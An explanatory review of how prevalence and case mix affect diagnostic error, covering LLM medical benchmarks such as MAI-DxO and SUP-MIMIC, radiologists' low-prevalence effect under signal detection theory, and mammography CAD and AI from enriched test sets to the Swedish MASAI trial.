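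The emergency result is some evidence that MAI-DxO is not strongly biased toward rare diseases. A system with that bias should have done much worse on typical patients, but MAI-DxO's score fell by only three points. The physicians' score rose, as one would expect if these patients had illnesses that generalists see more often.

How far this applies to an emergency department depends on how the researchers picked the patients. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), reports that the patients came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public collection of emergency records, and represented common reasons for a visit. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, describes the source as data on emergency admissions. If the set contains only admitted patients, it leaves out those whom doctors examined and sent home, who are the most likely to have had nothing serious.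 EconoTimes, IT之家 and 박 all give the accuracy on this set, but none of them gives a false-positive rate or describes how Microsoft selected the patients. The 80% accuracy is therefore not evidence that MAI-DxO recognises when a patient is well.

Including such patients would also require changing the scoring. Under the 2025 rules, a diagnosis gets full marks if it matches the published one or is a more specific version of it. If a patient's record says only "chest pain" because doctors ruled out everything dangerous, a judge might accept a particular heart disease as a more specific version of that diagnosis. The rules would have to count a serious diagnosis for that patient as an error.

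Other tests built from hospital records select patients by disease more openly. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* uses 574 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The set covers eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* uses a version with seven of these diagnoses, and another set of 2,400 patients with four acute abdominal conditions. These patients are more ordinary than those in the journal, since appendicitis is common. But the four groups exclude patients whose stomach pain went away without explanation, and emergency doctors must tell such patients apart from those with appendicitis. A set of realistic diseases can therefore still lack the patients who would show whether a model overcalls disease.

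Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients would use MAI-DxO and researchers would compare its assessments with independent assessments by physicians. If the study enrols people as they arrive, it will include many with minor problems and could measure false positives for the first time. Some months of follow-up would make the results more convincing, since a physician's first assessment can also be wrong. Because MIMIC records come from the same hospital, good results would be weaker evidence that the system works at other hospitals than the change from old records to live patients might suggest.

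### Models that usually answer no

*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 models tended to undercall disease in written cases, whereas several of the vision-language models overcalled it on chest X-rays. The researchers took records from the first 24 hours of intensive care and turned each patient's 448 measurements and other details into text. They then asked whether the patient had a particular diagnosis from a list of 200, and the models had to answer yes or no, even if they were unsure.

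Some questions concerned single patients, and others came in pairs, which the researchers deliberately made difficult. In one kind of pair, two patients had similar measurements but only one had the diagnosis. In the other, both had the diagnosis but had very different measurements.

Yu and colleagues call sensitivity "sick recall" and specificity "healthy recall". "Healthy" is misleading, because all these patients were in intensive care and the word meant only that a patient's record lacked the diagnosis in question. Every model's healthy recall was 30 to 48 percentage points higher than its sick recall. Yu and colleagues call this a bias towards "healthy" predictions and warn that it could lead to missed diagnoses.

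Comparing sick recall with the false-positive rate shows how much the answers depended on the truth:

| Model | Said yes, diagnosis present | Said yes, diagnosis absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 15% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 49% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 31% |

The last two models were no better than guessing. Mistral-7B answered yes more often when the diagnosis was absent than when it was present. Such a model answers no for most patients, with or without the disease, so it is hard to describe it as good at recognising patients without the disease. GPT-4o's answers depended on the patient, but its threshold for answering yes was so high that it found no more than half of the diagnoses.

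A model that tends to answer no can still give a patient more false diagnoses than true ones. Suppose a patient has 10 of the 200 diagnoses, and GPT-4o answers a question about each of the 200. At the rates in the table, it would confirm five of the 10 and wrongly confirm about 28 of the other 190. Yu and colleagues chose some of the comparison patients because they resembled patients with the diagnosis, so the number of false diagnoses should be lower in practice.

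The detailed scores need some caution because some of them are inconsistent. In the pairs where both patients had the diagnosis, Mistral-7B answered 16% of the individual questions correctly, yet it reportedly got both patients right in 28% of pairs. That is impossible if both figures come from the same pairs, because at least 28% of the individual answers would then be correct. Qwen2.5-14B's scores have the same problem. The general direction of the results is more trustworthy, because it was the same for all 13 models and the gaps were large.

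The pairs where both patients had the diagnosis also do not clearly show that models fail to recognise unusual forms of a disease, which is how Yu and colleagues explain the low scores. No model got more than 53% of these answers right, but a program that always said yes would have scored 100%. GPT-4o got 52% right on these pairs, about the same as its overall sick recall of 50%. If unusual presentations had been especially difficult for it, its score on these pairs should have been lower than its overall recall.

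### Why the two tests point in different directions

A player in SDBench must say what is wrong with the patient, and any answer other than a disease will be wrong, whereas in SUP-MIMIC the model is asked about one disease that somebody else has named. The same model could always name a disease when asked an open question and still reject most diseases that a questioner suggests, so the results are compatible. Neither predicts how a model would behave if a doctor asked whether anything was wrong at all.

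SDBench also lets an unsure model order another test, whereas SUP-MIMIC requires it to decide from a fixed list of measurements, without doctors' notes or scans. Some of the 200 diagnoses leave little trace in these measurements. Doctors usually confirm degeneration of the cervical spine with imaging, for example. The models also had instructions to judge only from what they were given and not to invent history or tests. A model that follows these instructions will often answer no because nothing in the list supports a yes. Three physicians on Yu's panel agreed that the measurements were enough to make reliable diagnoses, but their detailed review of features covered only five randomly chosen diseases.

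The rarity of the diagnoses may be another reason. Yu and colleagues removed the most frequent tenth of diagnoses from their list, so most of the rest will affect only a small share of intensive care patients. If 2% of a group have a condition, a doctor with no other information would be right to say no for everyone. The diagnosis was far more common than that in the researchers' pairs. A model whose answers reflected how rare a disease really is would therefore appear biased towards health, for the same reason that a classifier trained on balanced data appears biased towards disease in a screening clinic.

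The consequences of "correcting" such a bias depend on the setting. Yu and colleagues used the models' stated confidence to find the threshold at which the two kinds of error were equally common. For GPT-4o, this raised sick recall from 52% to 65%. By definition, healthy recall must then be 65% as well, compared with about 85% before. For 1,000 patients of whom 20 have the condition, the change looks like this:

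| | Diagnoses found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own yes/no answers | 10 of 20 | 147 | 7% |
| Threshold with equal error rates | 13 of 20 | 343 | 4% |

Three more patients would get the right diagnosis, but there would also be 196 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile for a fatal condition with a harmless confirmatory test, but it would not be for sleep disorders, another diagnosis on the list.

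Other tests of written cases have also found that models can both underestimate and overestimate medical risk. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergency cases. Liu and colleagues also asked four models whether women in a public diabetes dataset had a high or low risk of developing the disease within five years. Llama-3.1-8B rated 88% of the women who developed diabetes as high-risk, but also 51% of those who did not. At those rates, in a group of 1,000 women, 100 of whom would develop diabetes, the model would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag 459.

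Language models, like models that read chest X-rays, do not consistently overcall or undercall. The direction of error depends on the question format, the information available and the particular model.

### Whether a model's probabilities reflect how common a disease is

Pre-test probability is the probability that a patient has a disease before a test is done. Doctors estimate it by starting from how common the disease is among similar patients. A model that handled it well would give a lower probability for the same symptoms in a family practice than in a specialist hospital, and telling the model the setting could correct its tendency to report disease too often.

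If a patient's measurements are equally typical of people with and without a diagnosis, and 2% of such patients have it, the right probability is 2%, because the measurements add nothing. But in SUP-MIMIC, the models' two error rates were equal at confidence thresholds between 0.43 and 0.48, which suggests the models gave ambiguous patients almost even odds, whatever the disease. They still ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.83 for GPT-4o.

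This fits a model that judges how well the patient matches the disease and reports the match as if it were a probability, which is the kind of base-rate neglect that psychologists found in people. But the question itself may have misled the models. In a hospital, somebody who asks whether a patient has a particular disease usually has a reason to suspect it, so the question is evidence for the disease. In SUP-MIMIC, the researchers chose the disease, and the models had no information about how often the answer would be yes.

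Models sometimes mention base rates in their explanations. DeepSeek-V3 concluded that an 85-year-old man had degeneration of the cervical spine, mainly because scans find it in nearly everyone of that age. This is medically reasonable, but the test took its answers from diagnosis codes in the hospital's records, and staff may not code neck degeneration in a man with sepsis. The share of patients coded with the condition could therefore be far lower than the share who have it.

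Liu and colleagues tested the next step, in which a doctor turns a probability into a decision. The correct threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If missing a case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, so anyone with a risk above about 5% should count as high risk. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as missing a case, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. The researchers gave the four models 11 such ratios between these extremes and worded the instruction in three ways.

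Using the numbers inside each network, the researchers could separate women who developed diabetes from those who did not with an AUROC of up to about 0.83, similar to standard statistical methods on the same data. They could also tell from these numbers which kind of error the prompt had described as worse. The models therefore had both pieces of information they needed, but their answers did not combine them properly. The answers moved in the right direction for both kinds of error as the stated severity of the error increased, and in the right order, in only 2 of the 12 pairings of model and wording. More often, a larger number in the prompt pushed the answers in the same direction regardless of which error it applied to.

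These are small or medium-sized models from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. But if the result holds more widely, it affects how a hospital could correct a language model that overcalls. Telling the model that false alarms are harmful might not have the intended effect, and rewording the instruction might change the result. A hospital with access to a model's internal scores, as Liu and colleagues had with these openly available models, could correct those scores for prevalence and choose the threshold itself. With a commercial model that returns only text, it could use only the model's stated confidence.

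## Radiologists reading sets with many or few cancers

Radiologists also have a threshold for calling a film abnormal, although nobody can look it up or reset it. If that threshold depends on how many cancers they expect to see, they may read the same films differently in an enriched test set than in a clinic.

Psychologists study this with signal detection theory, which separates two factors that affect a reader's miss rate. Discrimination (d′) is how well the reader can tell abnormal cases from normal ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reader needs before calling a case abnormal.

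### Discrimination and criterion

In the simplest version of the theory, the reader feels some level of suspicion about each film. The levels for normal films form a bell curve, and those for films with cancer form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′. The reader recalls every woman whose film has a suspicion level above the criterion. Raising the criterion leads to fewer false alarms and more misses, but doesn't change d′ or the AUROC.

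Researchers can calculate both quantities from a reader's results:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The criterion, c, is zero when the share of cancers the reader misses equals the share of healthy women the reader recalls. A positive value means the reader is reluctant to call films abnormal.

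The best criterion depends on prevalence and on the cost of each error. Recalling a woman is worthwhile if the odds that she has cancer, given her film, are higher than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, the film's likelihood ratio must then be higher than:

[(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

In this invented example, a reader with a d′ of 2 uses the best criterion in four situations:

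| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 1.98 | 74% | 9% |
| 50% | 50 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 83% |

The third line describes roughly how a screening radiologist should behave. If the same radiologist read a set in which half the films showed cancer, and still counted a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy would be to recall nearly everyone. A classifier trained on balanced data has a similar problem, but a calculation can correct its threshold.

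### Rare targets in the laboratory

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for targets in simulated baggage X-rays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, an increase psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

A miss rate alone can't show whether the volunteers saw less or demanded more evidence. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, offered a third explanation, that people who answer "no" hundreds of times in a row start to answer too fast, and some misses are slips they notice at once. When people could correct their last answer, they missed far fewer targets.

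But slips do not explain the whole effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 40% to 60% of images had a target and one in which 1% to 30% did. Participants used a stricter criterion when targets were rare, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), measured against the spread among participants. The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero. Professional readers and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

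The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because the larger studies found smaller shifts. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met the criteria had usable data.

The shift was almost one standard deviation larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of confirmed "no" answers teaches people how rare the targets are. In some related tasks, where people sort items one at a time without feedback, the effect reverses, and people include more doubtful cases in a category as it becomes rarer. Radiologists seldom get immediate feedback on a screening film, so the effect may be smaller in a clinic than in the laboratory.

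### The same mammograms read twice

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working screening service. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names, and added them to the normal workload of a Boston hospital over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each mammogram. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

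The last two lines of this table follow from the formulas above:

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal films recalled | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The result was much the same after Evans and colleagues removed films that a radiologist had seen in both phases.

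The criterion moved in the expected direction, but that shift doesn't explain the whole change. If d′ had stayed at 1.37, the readers would have had to recall 42% of the normal films to find 88% of the cancers. They recalled only 27%, so they seem to have discriminated better in the laboratory. This could be chance, since the clinic figures come from single readings of 50 cancers and 50 normal films, and the difference in d′ of 0.42 has a standard error of roughly 0.3. Or people may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. That would lower d′, because a reader who never looks at the right spot misses the cancer without sparing any healthy woman a recall.

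The criterion c also moved much less than it should in theory. If the relative weight given to misses and false alarms stays the same, raising prevalence from 1% to 50% should lower c by about 3, but it fell by only 0.44. The prevalence formula used to correct a classifier's scores would therefore badly overcorrect a radiologist's scores.

The study could not isolate the effect of prevalence, because the readers in the laboratory also knew that no patient depended on them. This might have made them more careless or more willing to recall patients. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where readers missed more cancers. They could not run a cleaner comparison, because radiologists would notice if half the women at a screening service had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal films.

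### Whether discrimination changes too

In 2003 David Gur's group had 14 readers interpret chest X-rays at prevalences between 2% and 28%, and found that prevalence had no significant effect on the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This can be consistent with Wolfe's result, because a reader who only adopts a stricter criterion for calling an image abnormal will miss more cancers with the same AUROC. The group's 2008 reanalysis found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a change in criterion.

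Expectation alone may have little effect when the expected prevalence is less extreme. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest films twice. Fifteen of the films were abnormal. Before each reading, they told the radiologists how many were abnormal, not always truthfully. One group was told 9 the first time and 15 the second. The team found no evidence that this affected the experts' skill, as Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports. But 9 in 30 is about 100 times the rate of cancer in breast screening, and Caruso's analysis found larger shifts where the gap in prevalence was larger.

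*The "laboratory" effect* (2008), also from Gur's group, directly compared radiologists' performance in the laboratory and the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists reread, in the laboratory, mammograms they had read earlier in their own clinics, mixed with a common set that was new to all nine. Both sets were enriched. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035) and differed less from one another there.

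The d′ values from the Boston study suggest the opposite. The way researchers collect films might explain some of the difference. Many cancers are in a hospital's archive because a radiologist recalled the woman at screening, and a set built from these will make clinic readings look good. The Boston team deliberately included some cancers that the original reader had missed. Neither study settles whether radiologists see better in the clinic or in the laboratory. The evidence that their criterion moves is much stronger than the evidence that their discrimination consistently changes.

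Comparisons between different studies are even harder to interpret. *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability* (Kundel, 2000) surveyed 12 studies of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, with prevalence ranging from 0.9 to 476 cancers per 1,000 people. The index, d′, fell from 3.9 at low prevalence to 1.4 at high prevalence, which would suggest that radiologists are far better at finding cancers when they are rare. Kundel attributes the difference to the formula for d′, which assumes that films with cancer vary as much as normal films do. If films with cancer vary more, a stricter criterion for calling a film abnormal raises the calculated d′ even though the reader sees no better.

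This can account for only part of the drop. With the ROC slope of about 0.6 that Kundel proposed, d′ rises by 0.4 for each standard deviation by which a reader's criterion becomes stricter. Even a reader whose false-positive rate fell from 50% to 0.1% would gain only about 1.2, half of the 2.5 to be explained. Much of the rest probably comes from spectrum bias and verification bias, because screening studies include many clearly healthy people and may not check films read as negative.

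A difference in the images can also be mistaken for a change in how readily readers call an image abnormal. *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes* (Hardy, Flintham and Snaith, 2016) reported that radiographers had a sensitivity of 87.1% on a test bank with many abnormal images and 78.5% on one that matched a clinical workload. Specificity was about the same on both. If the radiographers had been readier to call images abnormal on the first bank, their specificity should have been lower there, so its abnormal images may have been easier to identify.

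### Comparing AI with doctors

Studies that compare software with radiologists, or test whether it helps them, often use enriched sets like these. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* lists, among others, one study in which 118 of 169 chest films had a nodule and another in which 75 of 421 showed lung cancer. Regulators also accept some enriched reader studies.

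Suppose an AI system with a fixed threshold had read the Boston films and achieved 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It would score the same in either setting, but the radiologists would not:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Invented AI system, either setting | 80% | 80% |
| Radiologists, laboratory | 88% | 73% |
| Radiologists, clinic | 70% | 80% |

In an enriched laboratory session, the AI would miss more cancers than the radiologists, but in the clinic it would find more than they do, with no more false alarms. The laboratory comparison would therefore hide the AI's advantage. If the radiologists had instead done worse in the laboratory than in the clinic, as Gur's nine did, the same kind of session would have made the AI look better against them than it would in the clinic.

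Reweighting does not solve this, because it treats each verdict as fixed. That is reasonable for software, which gives a film the same score whatever films come before it, but a radiologist might have judged the same film differently on an ordinary working day.

Some researchers tell readers that the set is enriched. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used 129 malignant and 129 benign cases and told its readers that the two were about equally common, to limit distortion of their thresholds. This should stop readers from guessing different prevalences and shifting their thresholds as they discover the real one. But it can't restore the threshold they use in the clinic, because in signal detection theory, a reader who believes that half the cases are cancer ought to call more of them cancer.

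Comparing AUROCs gets round the moved criterion, but a hospital still won't know how many cancers its own radiologists miss.

Testing at natural prevalence gives realistic human readings, but it can mean comparing AI and radiologists who apply different thresholds. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three AI products with the radiologists who first read the films of people attending health checks. All three detected more suspected lung cancers than the radiologists, but they produced between 65 and 147 false positives per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the radiologists. The radiologists were using a very strict criterion, so some of the AI's higher detection rate may only reflect a looser one. To find out how much, the researchers would have to raise each product's threshold until it produced as few false positives as the radiologists, then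 count the detected cancers again.

### Training readers on enriched sets

A trainee who read only ordinary screening films would see fewer than one cancer in every 100 women, so teachers use sets with a higher share of cancers. But these sets show trainees little of the variety of normal breasts. Radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* stressed the importance of recognising normal cases, and one said that formal teaching usually leaves this out.

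*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* measured how radiologists' performance changed after they worked through a training set with immediate feedback. On a second set, their sensitivity was 11.4% higher and their specificity 18.5% lower, though they did not spend significantly longer on it. Most of this looks like a looser criterion for calling a film abnormal, and the area under the ROC curve fell by 5.4%. But the share of lesions they located correctly rose by 18.7%, which a looser criterion alone might not produce. The two sets contained different films, so some of these changes may come from the films rather than the training.

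Other researchers have tried using enrichment to reduce missed targets. Wolfe's group tested seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of images with many targets, with feedback, into the long runs with few targets. This also increased false alarms. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses made people overcorrect and call too many films abnormal.

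The ideal remedy for a screening service would help radiologists find more cancers without shifting their criterion for calling a case abnormal. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, may have found something like this in a simple laboratory task. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and they missed fewer targets when the researchers scattered "probe" trials, with known targets and feedback, through the session. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that the probes drew attention to the target's features without changing how many letters participants inspected or how much evidence they required.

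Probes mostly helped participants find the kind of target the probes contained. When participants had to look for both T and O, frequent T probes helped them much less with O. If a hospital planted only known cancers that appear as masses in its workload, radiologists might therefore get better at finding masses but improve little at finding calcium specks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting such test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each film, which many screening programmes already do.

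Even a long course does not guarantee that readers learn a useful criterion for recall. In *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, radiographers trained for six months and then read a deliberately difficult set of 110 mammograms. They found a median of 73.3% of the cancers and recalled 49.5% of the women without cancer. American radiologists who read the same films in ordinary practice had found 13 of the 15 cancers (87%) and recalled 37 of the other 95 women (39%). The radiologists' d′ was about twice as high, but part of this gap could come from the setting rather than skill.

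### Advice from a model trained on too many rare cases

Radiologists increasingly see a model's opinion as well as the image, and the model may have learned from an unrealistic case mix. Von Felten and colleagues tested how people without medical training respond to such a model in a dengue experiment. Each of the 46 participants judged 60 cases with a model trained on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue, and 60 with a model trained on balanced data. For each case, they gave an answer, saw the model's advice and could then change their answer.

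The researchers picked cases so that each model was right exactly half the time. This kept one adviser from looking better than the other simply because it made fewer mistakes. They then measured how people responded when they disagreed with the model and one of the two was right:

| | Balanced model | Skewed model |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, model right: person switched to the right answer | 55% | 12% |
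| Person right, model wrong: person kept the right answer | 58% | 75% |

With the skewed model, people kept more of their own correct answers, abandoning them 25% of the time when the model was wrong, but they accepted a correction only 12% of the time when it was right. They were better at telling good advice from bad with the balanced model.

Despite their distrust, the skewed model's advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold. Their first answers, given before they saw any advice on the case, also shifted towards dengue as the session went on. Balanced advice made dengue answers less common over time.

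An adviser that is wrong half the time is much worse than either model was on the full test data, where the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the skewed one 73%. People might reasonably trust a better adviser more. The cases also conflicted with the instructions, which said that dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases. Dengue patients were about as common as the others in the balanced condition and more common in the skewed one. Someone who believed the instructions and refused to answer "dengue" would have rejected a lot of correct advice, so part of the 12% may reflect sensible use of the base rate.

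## Mammography software from enriched tests to screening trials

Radiologists in the United States have used software to help read screening mammograms since the late 1990s. Mammography is therefore one of the few areas where researchers can compare early results from enriched tests with later results from ordinary screening. The older software, computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots using features that engineers largely designed by hand. Over the past decade, deep learning systems that learn features from large collections of images have replaced it.

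### Marks on missed cancers

The early case for CAD came from collections of known cancer cases. In 2000, Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues published a study of 427 women whose breast cancer had been found at screening. They went back to each woman's previous mammogram, which had not led to a diagnosis. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these earlier mammograms had warranted a recall for more tests. The software marked the cancer on 89 of the 115, or 77%.

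CAD therefore seemed able to catch most of the cancers that radiologists overlooked. But a test set without healthy women can't show how many harmless marks a radiologist has to dismiss for each useful one. Suppose the software marks 80% of cancers and puts one harmless mark on every examination. In a test set of 100 women, half of them with cancer, there are 2.5 harmless marks for each marked cancer. In a screening service with five cancers per 1,000 women, there are 250. Radiologists might learn to ignore the marks or might recall many more healthy women.

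Warren Burhenne's team looked for extra recalls among 14 radiologists who had started using the software and found no increase. A much larger study in ordinary clinics found that recalls increased.

### CAD in American clinics

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published that study in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 sites, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after CAD was introduced, and positive predictive value fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. The drop in specificity means that false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* adds that biopsies increased by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate did not change. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that sensitivity rose,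 but not significantly in statistical terms.

In the clinics, the PPV lost more than a fifth of its value, but an enriched test would have made this loss look minor. If half the women in the test set had cancer and sensitivity were 80%, the same fall in specificity would have lowered the PPV only from 89% to 86%.

By then CAD was spreading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it in 1998, and government insurance programmes had raised their payments for it in 2002. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) put its cost at over $400 million a year and noted that most American screening mammograms used it.

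One study compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*, in The ASCO Post, reports that radiologists using CAD found more in situ cancers, which are abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue, but no more invasive ones. Among radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it, according to England and Jiang's *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* (2015). These radiologists may have been reassured when the software marked nothing.

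The results were better where CAD replaced a second radiologist. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial with 31,057 women in Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. Most of the women had their mammograms read both by two readers and by one reader with CAD. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, but the recall rate was higher with CAD, at 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

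### What the FDA asks of enriched studies

The FDA still accepts evidence from enriched datasets for this kind of software. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its nonbinding guidance first issued in 2012, describes a trial in real clinical conditions as one option, but says it may be impractical when a disease is so rare that the trial would need an excessive number of patients. A possible substitute is to have radiologists read a set of old cases in which disease is overrepresented, with and without the software. Developers can also run a "stress test" with unusually difficult cases.

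The document advises developers to collect cases from the population in which doctors will use the software, with an appropriate range of normal and abnormal cases. It advises against choosing cases by how well the software performs on them. If radiologists read the same films twice, the two sessions should be at least four weeks apart. For the main result, the FDA prefers a measure based on the ROC curve, such as AUROC, but also asks for sensitivity and specificity based on an explicit decision about whether to recall the patient.

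In an appendix on sources of bias, the FDA warns that a stress test may exaggerate the benefit of software that helps mainly with difficult cases. It also warns that enrichment may change how people read images, which it calls "context bias".

Having the same people read the same set with and without the software removes some of this distortion, because any shift in their criterion affects both readings. But this comparison doesn't show how they would react to hundreds of harmless marks for each useful one. The guidance also excludes triage software and devices that the FDA classes as combined detection and diagnosis, which leaves out much of the newer mammography software.

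### Deep learning in old mammograms

In 2020 McKinney and colleagues at Google published the best-known early result for deep learning in mammography. They ran their system on old mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women and compared its results with the radiologists' original decisions. The system reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4 points on the American mammograms, and by 1.2 and 2.7 points on the British ones. It also beat six radiologists in a laboratory reading of 500 of the American cases, among which cancer was far more common than in routine screening.

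Freeman and colleagues reviewed studies of mammography AI in 2021 and found that the results depended heavily on study design. Five small laboratory studies covered 1,086 women, 48% of whom had cancer. In all five, the AI system was more accurate than a single radiologist. Three large studies of old screening mammograms covered 79,910 women, 2.4% of whom had cancer. In these studies, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and none matched the joint decision of two or more radiologists.

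The contrast suggests that the laboratory studies overstated AI's performance, but verification bias in the large studies favoured the radiologists. If the software flagged a cancer that the radiologists had missed, and the cancer was not diagnosed during follow-up, the study counted the flag as a false alarm.

Google's next study shows that a natural case mix does not guarantee a good threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. It detected more cancers than the first human reader but also recalled more women, 6.5% compared with 5.5%. The team then ran it on new mammograms at 12 London sites across two services, without affecting anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other,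 while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

The system still separated cancers from normal films well, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both settings when the team used comparable definitions of cancer. The threshold was now too low because the team had set it on films from about 2016, and the new films were from 2023. In the older data, images from one manufacturer's newer machine already had a recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. After the team raised the thresholds, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The overcalling came from a change in the images rather than from enrichment, and raising the thresholds corrected only part of it.

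### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by a commercial AI system called Transpara. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, but radiologists were instructed to turn on the highlights only after reading the images.

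The detection results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, and the last three lines come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers found after a negative screening, before the next one is due or within two years. Their numbers here were calculated from the published rates.

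| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 76 more cancers detected with only 83 more recalls, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Because participants were randomly assigned, a difference in case mix is unlikely to explain the higher PPV.

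The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the software's scores. The software gave the top score of 10 to 7.2% of the examinations it scored, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of all the women. Their instructions were to recall everyone in the group with the very highest scores, about 1% of examinations, except obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of that group.

The trial also used the prevalence effect deliberately. Hernström and colleagues explain that radiologists saw the score before reading the films, so they knew whether cancer was likely. The team hoped for a "beneficial bias", with fewer false alarms among low-risk films and fewer misses among high-risk ones. Unlike an enriched set, the scores gave radiologists a roughly correct idea of how common cancer was in each group.

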